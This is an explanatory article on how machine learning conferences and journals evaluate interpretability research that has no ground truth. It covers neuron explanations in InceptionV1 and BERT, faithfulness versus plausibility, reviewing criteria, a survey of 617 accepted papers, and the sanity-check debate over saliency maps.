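# How Machine Learning Venues Judge Interpretability Research That Has No Ground Truth

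## Why is there usually no ground truth for an explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and passes them through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute a new number, its activation, and the network eventually outputs a label such as "beagle". The developers can inspect all of these numbers, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that they almost never know how the numbers together enable the network to recognise beagles.

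Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. Research on it is older than the name, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it back to studies of very small networks in the 1980s and earlier. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three strands. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, such as short decision trees. Others ask why a model made a particular decision, and often answer with a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the input said to have mattered most. (Explainable AI, or XAI, is the usual name for work on explanations meant for users.) Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal parts and computations that produce a whole class of behaviour.

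To test a classifier, researchers hold back some photographs that people have already labelled, run the network on them and count how often its answers match the labels. The labels are the ground truth, an independently known correct answer. Explanations can't be checked this way because no dataset records the true reason for each output. Annotators could outline the dog in every photograph, so that an explanation scores well if it highlights the outlined region. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* because the outline stays the same whichever model is being tested. It shows where the dog is, not which parts of the photograph the model used. If a classifier had learned to recognise dogs by the lawns they stand on, an explanation that highlighted the grass would be right but would fail the test.

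### How a conference decides

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences. The best-known general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Other venues include journals, workshops, laboratories' own publication series and online forums, which have looser or slower procedures.

At NeurIPS (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus supplementary material that reviewers need not read. Other researchers review the paper. ICML (2026) assigns four reviewers to each paper and requires at least three good reviews. Each reviewer writes an assessment and, at NeurIPS, scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. A more senior researcher, the area chair, reads the reviews and tells the authors which points could still change the outcome. The authors respond in a rebuttal, which NeurIPS scheduled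 for 22 to 27 July in 2026. They may report new results in the rebuttal but may not revise the paper. The area chair then discusses the paper with the reviewers and decides with a senior area chair whether to accept it.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355 of them (27.4%), after 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). That year, ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers. It asked that reviewers have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two publications as a primary author, and it gave them four weeks to review.

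A reviewer can weigh the evidence in a paper but can hardly redo the investigation. Redoing it is especially hard when the paper explains a neural network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), whose essay *Zoom In* set out a programme for tracing the internal workings of image classifiers, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons before concluding that most of them are understandable.

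### A neuron that detects dogs

In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) worked through the claim that neuron 4b:409 of InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. InceptionV1 is a classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog.

The obvious evidence is that the images in the dataset that most strongly activate the neuron show dogs. But Olah noted that the neuron might respond to snouts, or to a fur texture that occurs only on heads. It might also respond to something broader than dogs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is constructed to fire on only the first three, so "pet" is the correct description. Four candidate descriptions score as follows.

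| Description | Share of the firing images that fit the description | Share of the fitting images on which the neuron fires | Overlap (images in both groups, divided by images in either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the images that activate the neuron has only the first column of scores, where "animal" does as well as "pet". If the sample had contained no cats, "dog" would have scored perfectly in all three columns.

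The choice of inputs matters in real networks as well. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports on a neuron in the language model BERT whose most activating sentences in one dataset looked like song titles. Repeating the experiment on the same unmodified model with other datasets suggested a second and a third meaning.

Researchers can go further with feature visualisation, in which they adjust an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. For 4b:409, this produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head, which counts against the texture reading. They can also render an artificial dog's head from many angles and record the neuron's response. By reading the weights, Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which join in neurons that respond to both. Researchers can also edit the network. When Olah removed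 a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

Each of these tests rules out some rival explanations, but even someone who accepts all of the tests has no known correct explanation to compare against. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the network spreads some of its information about cars over neurons that otherwise seem to detect dogs. So "detects dogs" can be a true but incomplete description of a neuron. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) likewise notes that a neuron may respond reliably to dogs without being specialised for them. Olah remarked that machine learning has no tradition of evaluating such claims, so disagreement about them is unsurprising.

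### Three obstacles

The phrase "no ground truth" covers three problems, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The simplest reason is that researchers don't know the mechanism. It came from training rather than from a designer, and the way humans do the task is a poor guide to it. Sharkey and colleagues give several examples. Image models rely heavily on texture, so they may identify an elephant by its hide where a person would use its shape. Some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterward. As this last case shows, researchers can sometimes work out the mechanism later, at least when the network is small enough to analyze in detail.

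But more knowledge does not always help, because several explanations may fit the same facts. Rawal and colleagues took a network that predicts diabetes from medical measurements and applied four standard explanation methods to one positive prediction. The methods disagreed. For example, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes according to SHAP but in favour of it according to integrated gradients. The network was fully visible, but the methods define "importance" differently, and the weights do not determine which definition to use. Circuits, the subsets of components that researchers credit with a behaviour, have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that fit one behaviour in networks small enough for an exhaustive search, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the same question in real models.

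People also disagree about what an explanation is for. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may want a detailed account for safety, while the driver needs one short enough to take in on the road. Interpretability researchers differ too. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging findings by the concrete decisions they make possible outside interpretability research. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies a scientific standard, under which explanations should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict what the model will do. An engineer who fixes a fault by deleting the dog neuron may need no better description of it, while a scientist who wants to know what the neuron computes still has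 most of the work to do. Even a complete record of the mechanism would not settle their disagreement, because they want different questions answered.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that are often confused. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. For example, someone could train a second model to imitate human explanations, and its output would be fluent and sensible, with no guarantee that it reflected the first model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes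 the attached explanation for the model's real reason.

They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations as labels. This seems right for large networks, but it is too strong for networks whose mechanism somebody has built or worked out by hand, which makes those networks useful as test cases.

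An explanation can help users even when it is false, so good results with users cannot serve as ground truth either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although every explanation was false.

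Finally, they argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so a critic who looks for inputs on which the two disagree will find some. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. "Detects dogs" might be a very good explanation for photographs of animals and a bad one for photographs of traffic. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting the field's foundations before new methods, found that about 56% of interpretability papers at six recent conferences claimed to test faithfulness.

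### Matching the test to the claim

The best-known scheme for sorting evaluations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who distinguish three levels.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher measures whether they make fewer errors. The baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
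- Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a proxy, some formal property that stands in for understandability, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical.

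The levels range from expensive and specific to cheap and general, and the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. A paper claiming that the dog neuron helps engineers repair a classifier should test this with engineers and a faulty classifier. If the claim is that the label "dog" makes the neuron understandable, it would be enough to show people new photographs and ask them to predict when the neuron fires.

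The claim that the neuron detects dogs, taken by itself, fits the scheme less well. Deleting the neuron and measuring the classifier's errors involves no human participants, which would place the experiment on the third level. But the result bears directly on a claim about the network, rather than serving as a proxy for anyone's understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels follow from their definition of interpretability, which refers to a human. Their rule applies to mechanistic claims more easily than the levels do.

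Researchers can offer reviewers five kinds of evidence for a finding like the dog neuron. They can show figures, such as the row of photographs. They can make measurements on the network itself, for instance by activation patching, which replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a different image to see how the output changes. They can run studies with human users. They can test their method on networks whose mechanism they already know, either toy models small enough to work out in full or model organisms, which are realistic models in which someone has planted a property for the method to find. Or they can use the finding in a practical task, such as correcting the classifier's mistakes, and compare the results with those of methods that don't look inside the network.

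## What do venues ask for, and what evidence do accepted papers contain?

A reviewer of a paper about the dog neuron will find no official guidance on which of these kinds of evidence it needs. The current reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), ICML (2026) and ICLR have no criteria specific to interpretability. Neither do the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) or the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the main natural language processing conferences. NeurIPS mentions interpretability only as a metric that a particular application might call for, and ACL Rolling Review mentions it only as one way an engineering paper can offer an improvement without setting a new record. Both use the word for a property of a system, not for a kind of research whose claims need their own kind of checking.

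### The general rules

Reviewers of interpretability papers therefore apply the same criteria as everyone else. The venues differ mostly in how much novelty and importance count.

| Venue | What reviewers judge | Does the work have to be new or important? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Quality, clarity, significance, originality | Yes, but new insight into existing methods counts as original |
| ICML | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality | Yes, on similar terms |
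| ICLR | The question, its motivation, support for the claims, significance | It must add new knowledge, but need not beat the best existing results |
| TMLR | Whether evidence supports the claims, and whether some readers would be interested | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | Soundness, excitement, reproducibility, overall assessment | Less so for Findings, a second tier of publication, than for the main conference |

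All five want evidence that supports the claims, and some of their advice suits interpretability well. ICML tells reviewers to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses, and to rate soundness separately from impact. ACL Rolling Review lists common faults in papers, including vague key terms, claims broader than the sample behind them, and speculation presented as a conclusion. Suppose a paper shows a row of dog photographs and concludes that a neuron detects dogs. A reviewer could object that this is still a hypothesis. If the authors reply that earlier papers did the same, the reviewer may challenge that precedent under the same list if they think it unsound.

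But a reviewer who accepts the photographs as sufficient evidence doesn't break any rule either. The guidelines require support for claims but don't specify what counts as support for a claim about the inside of a network.

When the evidence falls short of a claim, authors submitting to TMLR can run more experiments or narrow the claim. They might change "this neuron detects dogs" to "this neuron fires on most of the dog photographs in this dataset", which is much easier to support. Unusually, under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, reviewers may not then reject the paper as insignificant if some readers could learn something from it. They should still reject bold claims that lack rigorous evidence. The journal gives separate certificates to papers that its editors consider especially significant. At a conference that also scores significance, an author who narrows a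 claim may score higher on soundness but lower on significance.

NeurIPS requires main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. One type is for negative results, which could suit a paper showing that a popular explanation method doesn't work. Such a paper must analyze the failure in depth, address a question that matters, and contradict a widely held belief. Interpretability specialists often distrust a method long before anyone has shown what is wrong with it, so reviewers could reject a careful demonstration as unsurprising, and the method's users would still have nothing to cite against it.

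The NeurIPS (2026) Evaluations and Datasets track is more open to this sort of work. It has separate categories for new metrics, stress tests of existing evaluations, and studies with human participants. A paper that proposes a new metric does not have to beat a baseline, and reviewers should value rigorously supported negative results. For user studies, reviewers look at how the researchers chose participants and designed the task, and check for ethics approval and fair pay. None of this is specific to interpretability, but the track would suit a paper that tests explanation methods rather than introducing one.

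These are the rules for 2026, and venues change them. In its *Review Form* (2022), ICML asked reviewers for opinions on relevance, soundness, novelty, completeness and writing. In 2026 ICML explicitly tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method. The papers counted below went through review between 2022 and 2026, so the 2026 rules can't explain what they contain.

### What reviewers do anyway

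Organisers write rules partly in response to bad reviewing, so the rules are a rough guide to reviewers' bad habits. ACL Rolling Review lists 16 objections that reviewers often raise and that often aren't real weaknesses, such as that the results are unsurprising, negative or short of the state of the art, or that the method is too simple. According to *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), the list grew from eight entries at a 2020 conference to 14 by 2023. The list gives no frequencies, so it shows that these habits exist but not how many papers are rejected because of them.

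One entry on the list is especially relevant to interpretability. Reviewers often suggest one more experiment, but under the guidelines a paper needs only enough evidence for the claim it makes. Further experiments are optional unless the reviewer can explain why the claim depends on them. This works well when people agree on how much evidence is enough. With the dog neuron, every test leaves some rival explanation possible, so a reviewer can nearly always name another experiment and give a respectable reason for it. Another reviewer may think two tests are plenty, and both would be following the guidelines.

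Training is a limited remedy because some reviewers may never take it. In the exit survey that Rogers and colleagues ran after ACL 2023, 13.4% of respondents to a question about training formats said they would probably never have time for reviewer training in any format. Only 11.4% of reviewers answered the survey, and those who skipped it are unlikely to be more interested in training.

Reviewers probably learn as much from examples as from rules. ICLR reprints two reviews from earlier conferences as examples, one leaning towards acceptance and one towards rejection. Both concern algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The second reviewer objects, among other things, that most of the results lack statistical significance and that an older method does better on the video game Pong. These are good objections because both methods play the same game for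 the same score. Someone who learned to review from these examples would know how to compare two game-playing programs but would have little idea what to ask about a circuit.

### What 617 accepted papers claimed

*Position*, which argues for putting foundations before new methods, also surveys what recent papers contain. The survey covers NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025. The researchers searched abstracts for "interpretability", "explainability" and the matching adjectives, then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the 617 papers that were mainly about the subject. For each paper, the model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what the authors claimed to have done. The averages below give each of the six conferences equal weight.

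| What the paper claims | Average | Lowest and highest conference |
|---|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% | 75–80% |
| It demonstrates a concrete downstream impact | 76% | 70–84% |
| It compares its approach with existing methods | 74% | 69–82% |
| It tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 49–63% |
| It is mainly about mathematical theory | 20% | 14–31% |
| It proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% | 13–24% |
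| It formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% | 7–16% |
| It includes a user study | 11% | 9–11% |
| It simulates a user study | 4% | 2–6% |

To check the model's answers, the researchers drew 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%). A sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere between about 70% and 96%, and 25 answers spread over 20 questions provide almost no evidence about any single row of the table. High agreement is also easy to get on questions that have the same answer for most papers. If 11% of papers have a user study, a model that always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time.

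Some rows are still more reliable than others. Authors who run a user study normally say so, and the user-study figure barely varies between conferences. Faithfulness is harder to code because, as *Position* itself points out, researchers test it in several ways that measure different things, and a method can pass one test and fail another. The 56% counts all papers that claim to have run any such test, regardless of its quality.

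The other 44% were not necessarily at fault. About half of all the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, which may come with no separate explanation whose faithfulness needs testing. Some papers may likewise not need user studies. A mechanistic interpretability paper that claims only to have found how a network adds numbers has no obvious need for participants. Mechanistic interpretability made up 19% of the papers on average, and its share rose at all three conferences, reaching 30% at ICLR 2025. *Position* mainly criticizes methods presented as useful to people and exempts research on model internals done for scientific understanding, but the percentages include both.

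Three quarters of the papers claimed a concrete downstream impact, as the second row shows. Yet *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a personal essay by one of the researchers behind the count, summarises it as showing that very few papers consider applications. The wording of the question explains much of the gap. Improving a model's performance in an experiment counted as downstream impact, and so did identifying a spurious correlation (a misleading cue such as the lawn behind the dog), so a paper could qualify even if nobody outside the laboratory used the method. The count therefore supports a narrower complaint, that authors usually claim some practical benefit but seldom test it with the people who are supposed to benefit.

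The researchers asked the same questions about papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and ACL 2025. Most papers there also presented new methods (77% at CVPR and 66% at ACL). User studies were more common than in the first set of papers, but still appeared in only 19% of CVPR papers and 20% of ACL papers.

### How users check explanations

The same researchers surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in their own projects. *Position* calls the respondents researchers and practitioners, but 24 of the 34 worked in academia, so the sample does not represent industry.

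When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 15 respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks suited to their subject, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study (respondents could give more than one answer). Eight had not checked, though five of them expected the explanations to be correct because they matched the respondents' existing beliefs. Comparison with expert knowledge, the most common check, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

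Fifteen of the 34 also said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, while 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Both can be true, since a false explanation may still prompt a useful idea. *Position* cautions, however, that people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

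Ten respondents chose their method because rigorous research backed it, while 18 cited ease of use or good documentation and 16 cited popularity. If these answers are typical, stricter reviewing would affect practice mainly by changing which methods become popular and get decent software.

### Earlier papers

The evidence is patchier for the years before 2023. *Position* quotes a systematic review by Nauta and colleagues (2023), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, which found that one in three of the papers it covered evaluated explanations only with anecdotal evidence. Anecdotal evidence here means a few examples that look right, such as a saliency map that highlights the dog in a photo.

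NeurIPS accepted four papers in 2021 with "interpretability" in the title. One called its feature attributions "obviously better" than the alternatives. None of the four tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. That is a serious failing if interpretability is meant to help engineers, but less serious if it is meant to help us understand networks, because a paper could measure faithfulness very well without showing any practical value. Four papers is a very small sample, and a title search misses interpretability papers that don't use the word in their titles.

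The earlier figure of one in three and the later 56% don't show that standards rose, because they measure different things. A paper that reported only how small its explanations were would fall into neither group, because it would have gone beyond anecdote without testing faithfulness. The two counts also cover different papers, and only the later one relied on a language model's reading of what authors claimed.

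### Why accepted papers don't reveal what reviewers want

These counts include only accepted papers, so we can't infer from them that reviewers reward new methods and don't care about user studies.

Accepted papers alone can't show whether reviewers favor user studies, because the acceptance rate also depends on how many submissions had one. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 interpretability submissions, and 28 of the accepted papers (11%) have a user study. If only 60 submissions had one, reviewers accepted 47% of the papers with user studies and 24% of the rest, so they apparently liked user studies, but few authors ran them. If 250 submissions had one, the rates are 11% and 30%, which suggests that reviewers counted user studies against a paper.

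There is a little evidence that the shortage starts with authors. Srinivas helped to organise "XAI in Action", a NeurIPS 2023 workshop that specifically sought papers on real applications but received few. This makes it hard to blame rejections alone, but it doesn't explain why so few people do the work. Reviewers might still have had an influence, since a doctoral student who needs a main-conference paper will choose projects with those reviewers in mind, and one workshop won't change that.

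Acceptance rates by subject would show whether reviewers treat interpretability more harshly or more leniently than other topics. Rogers and colleagues published such rates for ACL 2023. The main conference accepted 24.3% of the 189 direct submissions to the track for interpretability and analysis of models, and Findings accepted another 28.0%. The reported rates for the conference as a whole were 20.7% and 18.4%, which makes interpretability papers look easier to get accepted than the average submission.

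Most of that advantage comes from a difference in denominators. The overall acceptance rates are calculated from 4,559 direct submissions, while the 26 tracks in the report add up to only 3,693, probably because withdrawn papers count in the total but not in the tracks. Across the listed tracks alone, the average acceptance rates are about 24% for the main conference and 22% for Findings. By that comparison, interpretability papers did as well as others at the main conference and somewhat better in Findings, where soundness and reproducibility are the main criteria. Another 20 interpretability papers came through ACL Rolling Review, and 18 of them were accepted to the main conference or Findings, but authors using that route had already seen their reviews and tended to go ahead only if these were good.

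Comparing acceptance rates across conferences can also mislead, because the rates may not count the same submissions. ICLR's 2026 rate was 27.4% of all valid submissions, including more than 5,000 that authors withdrew, but 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. ICLR's retrospective on that year does not break the figures down by subject.

To learn whether a figure, an ablation or a user study persuaded reviewers, someone has to read the reviews of rejected papers alongside those of accepted ones, because even a perfect table of acceptance rates wouldn't show this. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers by default, whereas ICML and NeurIPS publish them only if the authors agree.

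## When does a figure count as evidence?

Researchers make a saliency map from one image and the network's answer to it. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high score for "beagle". The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed very slightly. The pixels with the largest values get the brightest colours, so the map might show a speckled bright patch around the dog. Many other methods adjust this calculation to get a cleaner picture. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network's layers. Its maps look nicer than plain gradient maps, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that they are not better in any clear sense.

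In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise rather than a photograph and use the gradient to choose each small change that makes a neuron fire more strongly. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron but don't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore constrain the search, for example by penalising fine detail, or by shifting and rotating the image slightly before every step so that only patterns that withstand these changes survive. They can also use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the picture realistic. This gives the most photographic results, but it can be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

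Saliency maps and feature visualisations are both easy to believe. When a saliency map is bright where the dog is, readers find it plausible because a person would look there too, but most of what they recognise comes from the photograph. In a feature visualisation, the snout emerges from noise, so it is harder to think of a source other than the model.

A figure also has room for only a few examples, and the authors choose them. Suppose a method gives a sensible-looking map for one image in ten. Someone who runs it on 200 images will get about 20 sensible-looking maps and can fill a figure with the best six. If they had drawn six images at random, the chance that all six maps would look sensible would have been one in a million. Chosen examples can show that a result occurs, but readers need a random sample or the full set to judge how often it does.

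Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show pictures for some random directions, meaning arbitrary combinations of neurons, and state in the caption that they hand-picked these for interpretability. A reader can conclude that some random directions look meaningful, but not how many. The article offers only their impression that random directions look meaningful less often than single neurons do. For the neurons, they put visualisations of every channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same thing in different parts of the image) in an appendix, so a sceptic can check the ones left out of the article.

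### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Showing every map would not help if the maps had little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test randomises the weights. The researchers computed saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They then replaced all the learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

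For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could do so only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. In their example of CT scans, if the explanations stayed the same when someone assigned the diagnoses at random, they could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

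Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps by ranking the pixels in each by importance and correlating the rankings, once with the sign of each value (whether a pixel counts for or against the label) and once without. They also used two standard measures of image similarity. They plotted the results as curves and set no numerical pass mark.

| Method | How it makes the map | What happened when the weights became random |
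|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect on the score of a small change in each pixel | The map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | Combines the patterns found by the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | The map changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values discarded at each layer | Almost no change (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Almost no change (fail) |
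| Gradient times input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value | Looked similar, but the signs became unrelated |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the image | Looked similar, but the signs became unrelated |

The last two rows show how misleading visual inspection can be. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation computed with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained because multiplying the gradient by the image puts the image's shapes in the map, even when the gradient is noise. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits on a black background, where every background pixel is zero and so gets zero importance from any network.

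Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no network at all. Its output looked strikingly like that of guided backpropagation. A crisp outline of a beagle is therefore poor evidence that the classifier used the beagle, since a formula that knows nothing about dogs would draw it too. (Brain-imaging researchers had learned a similar lesson from a scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon, and interpretability researchers have since randomised the networks under sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a combination of features.)

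The passes are less clear-cut than the failures. GradCAM's pass depends on which image-similarity measure one trusts. On one measure, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### Three reviews of the same evidence

In 2018, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) published the reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* along with the paper. All three reviewers thought the tests were a good idea, but they disagreed about how much more the paper needed.

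The first reviewer gave the paper a 7 for novelty and potential impact, but wrote that the test "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones". This is right. For example, a method that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern of dots would pass the test, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing about the network.

This reviewer also noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them, even in corners where GradCAM had assigned zero and the product should have been zero. They suspected a mistake. Although the paper was about the dangers of pictures, its pictures let the reviewer spot a possible error that a table of correlations would have hidden.

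The researchers claimed that saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, but at first they left readers to judge the resemblance by eye. The second reviewer wanted a simple correlation between the two and rated the paper marginally below acceptance, partly because it lacked measurements that would have been very easy to get. The first reviewer had asked for much the same thing but still recommended acceptance, though they would not have argued strongly against a rejection. The final version refers readers to a similarity score in the appendix for this comparison.

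The third reviewer wanted saliency methods that were not variations on the gradient, and a recommendation about which methods to use. After the rebuttal they raised their score to 8, pleased that the researchers had added more methods and some ImageNet results. They still wanted a thorough discussion of the label test. They had argued that a network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise its images, and that the features it uses to do this may also be useful for classifying them. If so, its maps should look like those of a network trained on the true labels. They made a similar point about a very simple network that Adebayo and colleagues had analysed to explain the edges in the maps. Such a network is more or less an edge detector, so a map full of edges might be a correct explanation of it.

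### Did the tasks confound the test?

Yona and Greenfeld developed this kind of doubt into a reply at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network responds to it, and a random network may too, since even untrained layers pick up shapes. The maps for both networks would then correctly highlight the digit. Photographs in ImageNet often have the same problem because they tend to show one centred object that matches the label.

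In statistical terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the network learns and also which images the researchers test it on. To remove its influence, Yona and Greenfeld average over different tasks that could have produced the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the saliency map of image x for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If Λ(x) is zero, the method's output does not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues' weight test is the special case in which t is always an ordinary task such as naming the digit.

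Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on different parts of the image than a random one would. In one, they removed the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to classify digits as complete or incomplete. In another, they divided ImageNet classes into two groups, placed a small picture from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled the pair according to the picture from the first group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

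The reply refutes the strongest form of the original claim, because a method whose maps change between networks on some tasks can't be independent of the network. But it does less to justify everyday use of guided backpropagation. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the plain gradient did change on ordinary images, so the networks differed in ways that guided backpropagation didn't show. An engineer who looks at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether it reflects anything the network learned. Although the reply is about how to evaluate saliency maps, its own evidence also consists mainly of example maps that the reader must compare by eye.

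Yona and Greenfeld worried more broadly that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to rank methods. Later use suggests another risk, that people will treat a pass as proof that a map is accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to its own image classifier's maps and found low similarity after randomisation. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the seeded dots would also have shown low similarity.

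### Patterns in ten sentences

Figures that show the examples that most strongly activate part of a network have a different weakness, which is that the pattern they show can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to respond to song titles when they used questions from Quora. In Wikipedia text, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

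To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was a random draw.

| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
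|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The last row shows the risk of having only one person interpret neurons. When each annotator is counted separately, people found a pattern in a third of the random sets. The number of patterns found per set ranged from about 0.6 for the most cautious annotator to 1.6 for the most generous.

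80% is far above 14%, so the patterns in the top sentences were mostly real. But it would be a mistake to treat them as the neuron's meaning, because random directions did just as well as neurons, and each annotated neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

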